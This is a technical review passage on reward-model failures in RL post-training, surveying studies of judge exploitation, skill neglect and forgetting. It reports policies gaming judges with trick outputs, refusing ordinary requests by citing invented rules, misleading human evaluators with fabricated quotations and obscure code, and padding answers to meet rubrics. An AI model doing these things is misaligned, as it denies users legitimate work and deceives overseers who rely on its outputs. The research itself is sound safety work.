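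The size of the advantage explains why Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. With eight answers per group and a share $q$ of them accepted, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is almost 1.9 on hard problems, where vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training, and about 0.7 on easy ones, where they accepted nearly two thirds. Training therefore rewards exploits most on the problems where the policy has the most to learn.

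The judge's size mattered little. The smallest, a specialist verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. The largest, a general-purpose model with 35 billion parameters, accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer on 85% of problems.

In these experiments, only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 patterns, far too few for training to reinforce, so the team added the patterns to the fine-tuning data. Ordinary wrong solutions don't need to be added, because a policy that fails two thirds of its arithmetic problems already produces hundreds of them. Even a judge that accepts only a small share will reward some at every step.

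### A small judge with time to reason

Judges that reason before giving a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions with no single right answer. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its ratings. Some of these smaller judges gave a rating directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The team then trained policies of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge rate the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

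Non-reasoning judges of every size led to overoptimisation. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold ratings fell. With larger judges, gold ratings peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues had found. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was larger than every policy, didn't prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

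The gold ratings kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy did far better under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, half its size, than under the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the ratings declined, but less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The table compares several judges. Agreement with the gold judge's ratings is Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

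| Judge | Parameters | Agreement with gold judge | Gold ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| No reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 14B | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, but not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 8B | 86.0 | Overoptimised |
| Reasoning, about 43 tokens | 8B | 79.9 | Overoptimised |
| Reasoning, about 200 tokens | 8B | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 980 |
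| Reasoning, about 980 tokens | 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, trained in the same way | 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide here to how well it will train a policy. The second judge in the table agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, yet its policies still collapsed. The amount of reasoning made a large difference among three 8-billion-parameter judges that were otherwise the same. A judge's capacity therefore depends on how much it reasons as well as on its size. The computation this reasoning requires removes some of the appeal of a small judge. Liu and colleagues had to set aside as many machines for the reasoning judges as for training the policy.

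The gold ratings rose without the answers improving. By step 1,100, the Llama policy was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, it declined, citing invented platform rules against writing essays. It then added a note praising its own refusal, and gpt-oss-120b gave the answer a 9. The policy did the same across the 100 examples the team examined. Adding a warning about this kind of answer to the gold judge's instructions did not help.

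The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared answers in pairs, used a related trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

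The gold judge rated this policy among the best in the experiment, even though it had lost the ability to write an essay for a user who wanted one. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score can't be used to detect an error that both models share. Such an error was especially likely here because the small judge had learned to reason by imitating the gold judge. Liu and colleagues take the failure of the judges without that training as a sign of how valuable detailed supervision is, but those judges may also have been worse at passing on the gold judge's weakness.

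For the same reason, the table can't show that longer reasoning leads to better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the gold model gave its verdicts without reasoning, and the policies trained with reasoning judges were worse. In both experiments, the gold standard favoured policies whose judges worked the way it did.

### Refusals under a hand-written reward

Refusing is an easy exploit because one short answer fits almost any prompt. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images, some of them risky. A good policy would refuse only the risky questions. The reward came from hand-written rules, so this experiment tests a crude reward, not a small reward model.

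In the simplest version, refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. For a harmless question, answering earned 1.5 points and refusing lost 1.5. A policy that puts the chance of risk at $P$ does better by refusing whenever

$$3P - 1.5(1-P) > -3P + 1.5(1-P)$$

which is true for any $P$ above one third. The reward therefore pays the policy to refuse many questions that are probably harmless. A separate judge with 235 billion parameters classed 42.6% of the smallest policy's answers as reward hacking, a label that covered needless refusals and stock phrases, and 18.3% of the largest policy's. Larger policies can presumably tell harmless from risky questions more reliably, so they face fewer doubtful cases. But even the largest policy gave a worse answer than before reinforcement learning on 54.9% of the test questions.

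Reinforcement learning seems to have created many of these failures. In several settings, hacking was more common than average among the answers that the reward scored above the starting model's. A second reward design, which also gave points for words that appeared in a reference answer, reduced hacking at every policy size. Adding points for naming objects in the image increased it again, by 2.2 percentage points for both the smallest and largest policies. A policy can name an object without using it to answer the question, so the extra check added another way to exploit the reward.

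### Answers that mislead people

If LLM judges share their errors, people might still catch what the judges miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. It learned from one of two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's ratings of such arguments. The paper does not give the reward models' sizes. In the second task, the policy wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how the study's evaluators checked code.

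The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
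|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the policies were correct. The trained reading policy argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with more plausible invented quotations. The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but failed nearly three quarters of the full test set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

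Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than they did from policies trained on the flawed reward. So the flaws in the reward caused most of the effect. The policies trained on the flawed reward kept their ability to answer questions and solve programming problems, but their work became harder for a person to check. A developer who asked the same evaluators to label the next batch of answers would build the evaluators' mistakes into the next reward model.

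### Criteria that only seem to be met

Grading answers against a list of specific criteria should make it harder for a vague answer to pass. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this with medical and science questions. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a verifier that checked each answer against criteria written for that question. The paper compares a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini (whose size OpenAI has not disclosed), with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. On individual criteria, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of a reference panel of three frontier models 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong one agreed 92% of the time in both.

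Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the verifier's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy may have already met the easier criteria, which could explain part of the rise. But with the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, so most of the rise probably came from the policy exploiting the weak verifier's errors.

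The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied, or a claim that lacked the required reason or qualification.
- In 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic, but not the specific point.

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in almost the same proportions. A policy can exploit all three kinds of mistake by mentioning many topics without being precise about any of them. Under the weak verifier, the policy's medical answers became about four times as long.

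In medicine, the rejected share followed a very similar curve for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points at every size. The larger policies gave better answers, satisfying more criteria in the panel's judgment, but the verifier's errors made up much the same share of their new gains.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept its gains. Both finished well above their starting scores, so by this measure neither had lost medical skill.

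The result changes when the judges don't use criteria. The researchers asked the panel to compare the original policy with the version trained using the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of medical questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.1 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

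A better verifier would not have prevented this decline. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. The policy got better at including what the criteria rewarded but no better at avoiding faults. Each extra statement could earn credit if it matched a criterion, and usually lost no credit if it was false.

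## Skills lost because the reward model does not score them

Neglect is the loss of a skill that does not affect the score. It is harder to explain than exploitation because performing the skill badly does not raise the score. In idealised training, an unscored skill would change very little, so neglect probably comes from the ways real training differs from that ideal.

### What ideal training would change

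Imagine a policy that can set the probability of each answer to each prompt separately, and training that continues until no better policy exists. For a single prompt, the objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. It can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

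where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, the best policy is $\pi^*$. It keeps the starting policy's answers and multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Now suppose that every answer has a style $u$ and is either correct or not, which $s$ records, and that the reward model responds only to style. Then

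$$\pi^*(u,s)=\pi_0(s\mid u)\cdot\frac{\pi_0(u)\,e^{r(u)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The fraction is the new share of answers in style $u$. Dividing by it leaves $\pi^*(s\mid u)=\pi_0(s\mid u)$, so answers in a given style are correct exactly as often as before training. Overall accuracy can change only if the mix of styles changes.

A reward model that does not score correctness can still lower accuracy substantially if it favors a style that is more common in wrong answers. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are confident and half are hedged, and 50% of the confident answers and 80% of the hedged ones are correct. Overall accuracy is 65%. If the reward model gives confident answers two extra points and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Confident answers then make up 88% of all answers, and accuracy falls to $0.88\times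 50\%+0.12\times 80\%$, or about 54%. If the reward model had instead preferred hedged answers by the same margin, accuracy would have risen to about 76%, even though it still would not have scored correctness.

In this example, accuracy can never fall below 50%, the rate for confident answers. But with $\beta$ at the InstructGPT value of 0.02, a reward lead of only 0.1 points would make more than 99% of the answers confident, which would bring accuracy close to 50%.

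Whether this counts as exploitation depends on why the reward model favours confidence, though the drop in accuracy is the same either way. If users want confidence for its own sake, the higher scores are correct and training has only neglected accuracy. If the raters took confidence as a sign that an answer was right, the reward model overrates confident answers and the policy exploits that error.

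When all possible answers to a prompt score the same, the formula gives $\pi^*=\pi_0$, so the policy does not change. If the policy could also adjust its answers to each prompt separately, training on recipe prompts would not push it to change its translations. The ideal case therefore cannot explain losses on tasks missing from the training prompts.

### Interference through shared weights

In a real policy, all answers share the same weights. If a training step on a chat prompt changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the log-probability of some answer $y'$ to an unrelated prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

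$$\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\Delta\theta$$

This is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. A single step may barely affect translation, but the effects of thousands of steps can add up.

How much a model forgets in this way depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used either supervised training on given answers or GRPO with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. They then tested each model on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Those scores stayed nearly level under GRPO as the model improved at its new task, but fell substantially under supervised training, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

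This goes further than NVIDIA's argument that reinforcement learning preserves old knowledge that still earns reward, because the model earned no reward for these benchmarks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on prompts from the new task. This quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in the language models.

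Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it only reweights answers the model already gives, which tends to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The image network forgot even less when it was trained on supervised labels chosen to match its original behaviour as closely as possible. Learning from mistakes was apparently not essential either, since a method that reinforced only the successes among the model's own sampled answers also kept the model close to where it began.

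These results seem to conflict with InstructGPT, which lost a great deal during PPO. The kind of reward is one likely reason. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the nearest policy that always solves it is the original one restricted to its correct answers, at a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$. For a problem solved half the time, that is only 0.69, and once every answer is correct, moving further cannot raise the reward. A reward model's score can usually keep rising, so training keeps moving the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use a reward model, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, exploitation can also cause neglect, because a policy that moves far from the original to exploit its reward model would forget more of its other skills.

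The KL penalty in RLHF does little to prevent such losses, even on the training prompts. It uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, whereas the forgetting law uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, and the order matters for rare behaviours. Suppose the starting policy uses a certain method in 1% of its answers, and training reduces this to one in a million. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is about 0.08, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is only about 0.01. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty for abandoning the method would be 0.0002 points.

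### Competition for a limited budget

Two qualities can also compete for something limited, such as the length of an answer. The formula for the ideal policy still holds, but an answer that uses more words on what the reward model scores has fewer left for everything else.

Let $a$ be the share of an answer devoted to explaining and $b$ the share devoted to checking, with $a+b=1$. If both have diminishing returns, so that the answer's value is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, an even split is best and gives a value of 1.41. A reward model that scores the explanation perfectly but ignores checking rewards only $\sqrt a$. It leads the policy to $a=1$ and $b=0$, where the value is 1.00, or 29% below the best possible.

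The path to that point looks just like overoptimisation. If the policy starts at $a=0.2$, the answer is worth 1.34. Training raises this to 1.41 at $a=0.5$, then lowers it to 1.34 at $a=0.8$ and finally to 1.00. The curve that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the gold score rises and then falls, could therefore come from a policy exploiting errors or from a small reward model that does not score some quality the gold model scores.

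*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a common resource. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could score better by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resource for one that the objective includes.

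One example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the system optimises only the first two, which are easier to measure, total value rises for a while and then falls below where it began. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

How bad the outcome gets depends on how low the neglected attribute can fall and how much each further decrease lowers the value. In the example with explaining and checking, $b$ stops at zero and the value never falls below 1. If the value were $\log a+\log b$, it would fall without limit as $b$ approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under fairly general conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

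Economists studied this problem much earlier, in the context of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built a model that can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. If an employee has several duties and only one is measurable, a bonus for that one draws attention away from the others, so it may be better to pay no bonus even if the measure is accurate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this work to AI systems that optimise measurable stand-ins for what people want. The comparison suggests that a developer with a narrow reward model may do better to train against it only lightly, however accurate it is within its range.

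This is all theory, and it applies to a language model only where some limit constrains the model. A policy that wastes words, as NVIDIA's did at first, can become briefer and improve in several ways at once, so the budget model applies only after that waste is gone.

### Scores that barely differ

A reward model can take a skill into account and still hardly train it, if good and bad performances get nearly the same score. For example, a reward model whose scores depend heavily on confidence and very slightly on correctness may do little to train a policy to answer correctly.

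| Answer | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 0.81 | +1.02 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| Hedged and correct | 0.21 | −0.98 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0.20 | −1.02 |

The reward model always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one of the same style. But the advantages of the two correct answers add up to only +0.03, compared with +2.00 for the two confident ones. Training therefore reinforces correctness so weakly that it does almost nothing to stop the policy's other learning from interfering with it.

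Once the hedged answers disappear, only scores of 0.81 and 0.80 remain. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it would turn this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. That helps if the difference reflects correctness, but if the reward model's random errors are also about 0.01, GRPO magnifies those too.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse how the spread of scores affects training. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers a policy actually gives. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount is at least proportional to

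$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for the gold reward as well as for the reward model's own score, and it holds however accurate the reward model is. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that a reward model with perfect rankings can be arbitrarily slow to improve the gold reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate one succeeds by giving a single, very good answer a much higher score than all the rest.

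The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Five reward models were trained starting from that same policy, so they were no smaller than it was. On pairs of the policy's own answers, they picked the better one between 59% and 66% of the time, with reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together. It picked the better answer every time, but its reward variance was only 0.11, and the gold reward rose significantly more slowly with it than with the less accurate models.

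After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with a combination of the two. The correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when the gold reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

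Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so a reward model that trains one policy well can give another almost no signal. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that the best choice depended on the policy being trained. If a strong policy's answers differ mainly in ways a small reward model cannot detect, their scores will be close together, even if the reward model is accurate on a benchmark of more varied answers.

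Scores can also tie exactly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, counted ties while training policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. The judges were larger than the policies, with 3 and 20 billion parameters. The policy gave eight answers to each question, and the judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. When the judges scored one criterion at a time, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers to the same question received identical rewards. In 3% to 8% of the groups, all eight rewards were the same, so those groups gave GRPO no learning signal.

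Asking for all the verdicts at once made things worse, mainly for the smaller judge. The table shows the results for science questions.

| Judge | Policy | Tied pairs, one criterion at a time → all at once | Groups with no signal, one at a time → all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1.5B | 32.5% → 57.0% | 4.7% → 25.3% |
| 3B | 1.7B | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% |
| 20B | 1.5B | 32.8% → 32.7% | 6.4% → 6.6% |
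| 20B | 1.7B | 28.9% → 35.9% | 4.3% → 7.6% |

When given the whole list, the 3-billion-parameter judge marked more criteria as met, especially those near the beginning and middle. A criterion that the judge always marks as met no longer affects training, so each lenient verdict slightly reduces what the reward covers.

The effect on the policies was smaller than one would expect from these numbers. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.49 on held-out science questions when the judge received all the criteria together and 0.52 when it received them separately. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the two scores were about equal. When the 20-billion-parameter judge gave verdicts without explanations, 39% of the medical groups had no signal, yet the trained policy did as well as one with only 6% such groups. Ties waste training, but a long enough run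 may make up for it. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the policies lost skills that the criteria left out.

### Forgetting what the policy has already solved

Policies can forget how to solve problems they once solved, even when the reward only checks whether the answer is correct and the training problems never change. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, letter-arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and programming. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

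Once a policy solves a problem every time, all the answers in its group score 1, and the problem stops influencing training while other problems keep changing the weights. If the policy starts to fail the old problem occasionally, the answers' scores differ again and training can restore the skill. But a policy that has drifted too far may never produce a correct answer to reinforce. With eight answers per group, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time gets no correct answer in about two thirds of its groups, and one that succeeds 1% of the time gets none in 92%.

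The table shows the percentage of test problems the policy solved before and after training, both in one attempt and at least once in 64 attempts. The last column shows what the team calls *unrecovered loss*, which is the policy's best success rate on each problem at any point minus its final rate, averaged over all the problems.

| Task | Policy | One attempt | 64 attempts | Unrecovered loss (points) |
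|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 → 93.4 | 76.4 → 98.0 | 5.7 |
| Letter arithmetic | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.4 → 31.8 | 22.4 → 31.8 | 0.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5 → 23.1 | 63.6 → 54.0 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3 → 19.7 | 60.2 → 42.7 | 7.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3 8B | 23.7 → 34.4 | 77.3 → 68.8 | 17.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3 1.7B | 32.2 → 63.0 | 84.8 → 70.3 | 7.9 |
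| Programming | Qwen2.5 3B | 42.4 → 66.7 | 85.8 → 80.0 | 6.3 |
| Programming | Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 → 60.5 | 80.8 → 69.8 | 9.1 |

Every policy improved its first-attempt score, which is the score developers usually report. The 8-billion-parameter policy's 10.7-point gain in mathematics was a net figure. Counting each problem at its best score, the policy gained 28.2 points, but it then lost 17.5 of them. In mathematics and programming, all six policies also solved fewer problems in 64 attempts than before training, because they no longer found some solutions that they used to find occasionally.

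The letter-arithmetic policy forgot little because it stopped learning early. Within about 150 steps, it no longer produced correct answers to the training puzzles it had not mastered, and the share of puzzles that gave any training signal dropped towards zero. By the end, 64 attempts solved no more test puzzles than one attempt. When the team mixed earlier successful answers back into training, the policy reached 58.6% instead of 31.8%.

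Shen and colleagues tested whether the changing mix of problems and answers caused the skill loss. They saved the successful answers from each reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training of fresh copies of the starting model. They trained one copy on the answers in the order the original policy had produced them, and another on the same answers shuffled. The copy trained in the original order had more unrecovered loss in all six settings. For the Llama model in programming, the loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

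Ties alone did not cause this, because the pattern remained when the team kept the answers from groups in which every answer was correct, so that solved problems stayed in the data. The policy's answers also change during training, and later ones can replace earlier ones that worked equally well.

A scalar reward model would change this process, though none of these experiments measured how. Its scores rarely tie, so a problem that the policy always solves would still influence training. But the answers would differ only in style, length or confidence, and training would keep changing those. That might help the policy keep its ability to solve the problem, or make it lose that ability faster.

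A model can also get worse at particular skills within a task. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on one-step problems from four invented symbolic systems, such as combining the settings of a cipher machine. They rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct one. Most skills improved, but the Llama and Gemma models became noticeably worse at some they had already mastered. The Qwen models had only slight losses.

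GRPO raises the average reward, which can rise even while one skill gets much worse. If nine skills improve from 30% to 70% and a tenth falls from 95% to 60%, the average still rises from 36.5% to 69%. Some of the pattern also arises because a skill that starts near 100% has little room to move except downwards.

Small losses of this kind matter more in long tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the success rate on problems of two to five steps was close to the product of the success rates on the individual steps. If a policy's accuracy on each step falls from 95% to 85%, its chance of completing a five-step problem falls from 77% to 44%, but a benchmark of short questions would show a decline of only ten points.

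| Work | Policy | Reward model or judge | Did it measure lost skills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3B | None; success check | Yes, on unrelated tasks |
| Shen and colleagues | 1.7B to 8B | None; answer check | Yes, on the same kind of task |
| Wang and colleagues | 3B to 12B | None; answer check | Yes, on the same tasks |
| Razin and colleagues | 2.8B | 2.8B | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5B, 1.7B | 3B, 20B | No |

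InstructGPT is the main case that both used a reward model and measured lost skills, but its experiments did not isolate the cause of the losses. The other experiments either measured lost skills without a reward model, or used a reward model or judge without measuring lost skills. There is good evidence that models lose skills because the reward model does not score them, but very little on whether a smaller reward model makes this worse.

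### Why small reward models are often narrow

The most plausible reason a small reward model would neglect some skills is that it lacks the capacity to judge many kinds of answer, though it may judge one kind well. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) compares models trained on one kind with a model trained on several. The models had 150 or 400 million parameters and learned to pick the better of two answers. Some specialized in conversation, reasoning (mathematics and code) or safety (when to refuse a request), while another, with 400 million parameters, learned all three. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%.

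| Reward model | Parameters | Conversation | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| One model for all three | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Three specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |

The 400-million-parameter reasoning specialist matched a reward model 175 times its size. But when a model of the same size was trained on all three subjects, it lost 8 to 15 points on each, and on average it did worse than the 150-million-parameter specialists. Pan also tried merging the specialists by averaging their weights, but the merged model did not perform well in every subject. A developer who wants a very small reward model therefore has a reason to choose a specialist, but a specialist leaves more of the policy's skills unscored.

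The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model somewhat overstates how well the small models perform, because they were given both answers together, whereas RewardBench normally has a reward model score each answer separately. Pan did not train any policies against the small models, so it is unknown how reliable they would remain under optimisation.

Conversation was the weakest subject for Pan's large specialists, but this does not seem to be true of small reward models in general. Pan suggests that the underlying models had little experience of conversation and that good public data on conversational preferences is scarce. Some extra training on conversations raised the score from 78.8 to 83.9. The older OpenAssistant model, also with 400 million parameters, does better on conversation than on anything else. Size may limit how much a reward model can cover, but its training data strongly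 influences which skills it leaves out. Hou and colleagues found a similar dependence on training data in much larger models. Their process reward models with step-by-step training only in mathematics did not reliably carry over to other tasks.

The OpenAssistant model's 38.5% on reasoning is also well below chance. A reward model that scores the worse answer higher more than 60% of the time would train the policy to reason badly, rather than merely fail to preserve its reasoning, so a gap in coverage can also allow exploitation.

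## Tests and remedies that separate exploitation from neglect

A more accurate reward model should restore a skill that the policy lost through exploitation, and broader training should restore one that it lost through neglect. Each remedy is therefore also a test, since its success is evidence of how the policy lost the skill.

| Test | Expected under exploitation | Expected under neglect | Why the result can be ambiguous |
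|---|---|---|---|
| Have the reward model score old and new answers to the skill's own prompts | It accepts more wrong answers as training goes on, and scores the new answers higher | It scores the old answers at least as high | It may be rewarding a style that merely goes along with errors |
| Best-of-n with the untrained policy | The skill falls as $n$ grows | The skill holds, since no weights change | Selecting for a style can lower accuracy without any forgetting |
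| Same training with gold reward | The skill survives | The skill still falls if the gold reward doesn't cover it | A gold reward that does cover the skill prevents both kinds of loss |
| Replay of older training data | Helps little while wrong answers still earn reward | Restores the skill | Replay also pulls against the reward, and may miss the skill |
| Averaging weights with the starting model, or a stronger KL penalty | The loss shrinks | The loss shrinks | Both remedies undo or prevent change of every kind |
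| A different prompt or answer format | The skill may return | The skill may return | It shows whether the ability survives, but not why it disappeared |
| Larger reward model, same data | The loss shrinks | The loss remains | A larger model may pick up faint signals about the skill, and it still learns any errors in the labels |
| Same reward model, broader data | The loss remains, or grows if the model is too small for the extra range | The loss shrinks, if the training prompts include the skill too | New data can also correct old errors |

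Scoring old and new answers takes no extra training, but measuring the reward model's error rate only at the start is not enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on the untrained policy's medical answers, and its errors made up a growing share of the new credit it gave during training. A developer also cannot guess the error rate from a model's size. A gpt-oss model with 20 billion parameters wrongly gave credit in 5.0% of its medical verdicts, while a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, did so in 37.1%.

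Best-of-n is the cleanest way to rule out forgetting because it changes no weights. Gao and colleagues measured a best-of-n curve that still turned down, so interference between skills cannot explain the decline.

A fair gold reward test keeps the prompts and the list of scored qualities the same and changes only how accurately the reward measures them. Suppose a developer instead replaces a chat reward model with a gold reward that also scores translations, and adds translation prompts. Translation would stop getting worse whether the cause was exploitation or neglect, so the result would not show which one was responsible.

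### Mixing the old policy back in

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the main remedies for forgetting on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policy. The team trained the policy on conversations in which an assistant should be helpful and harmless. In each round, the policy generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and fell later.

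The remedy that worked best was also one of the simplest. *Weight averaging* mixes each weight of the trained policy, $\theta$, with the same weight before reinforcement learning, $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising differences from the starting model's outputs (the KL penalty). Every method reduced the benchmark losses but also gave up some reward. Averaging lost the least reward for a given amount of skill in nearly all comparisons. It also beat the KL penalty when the team trained with PPO.

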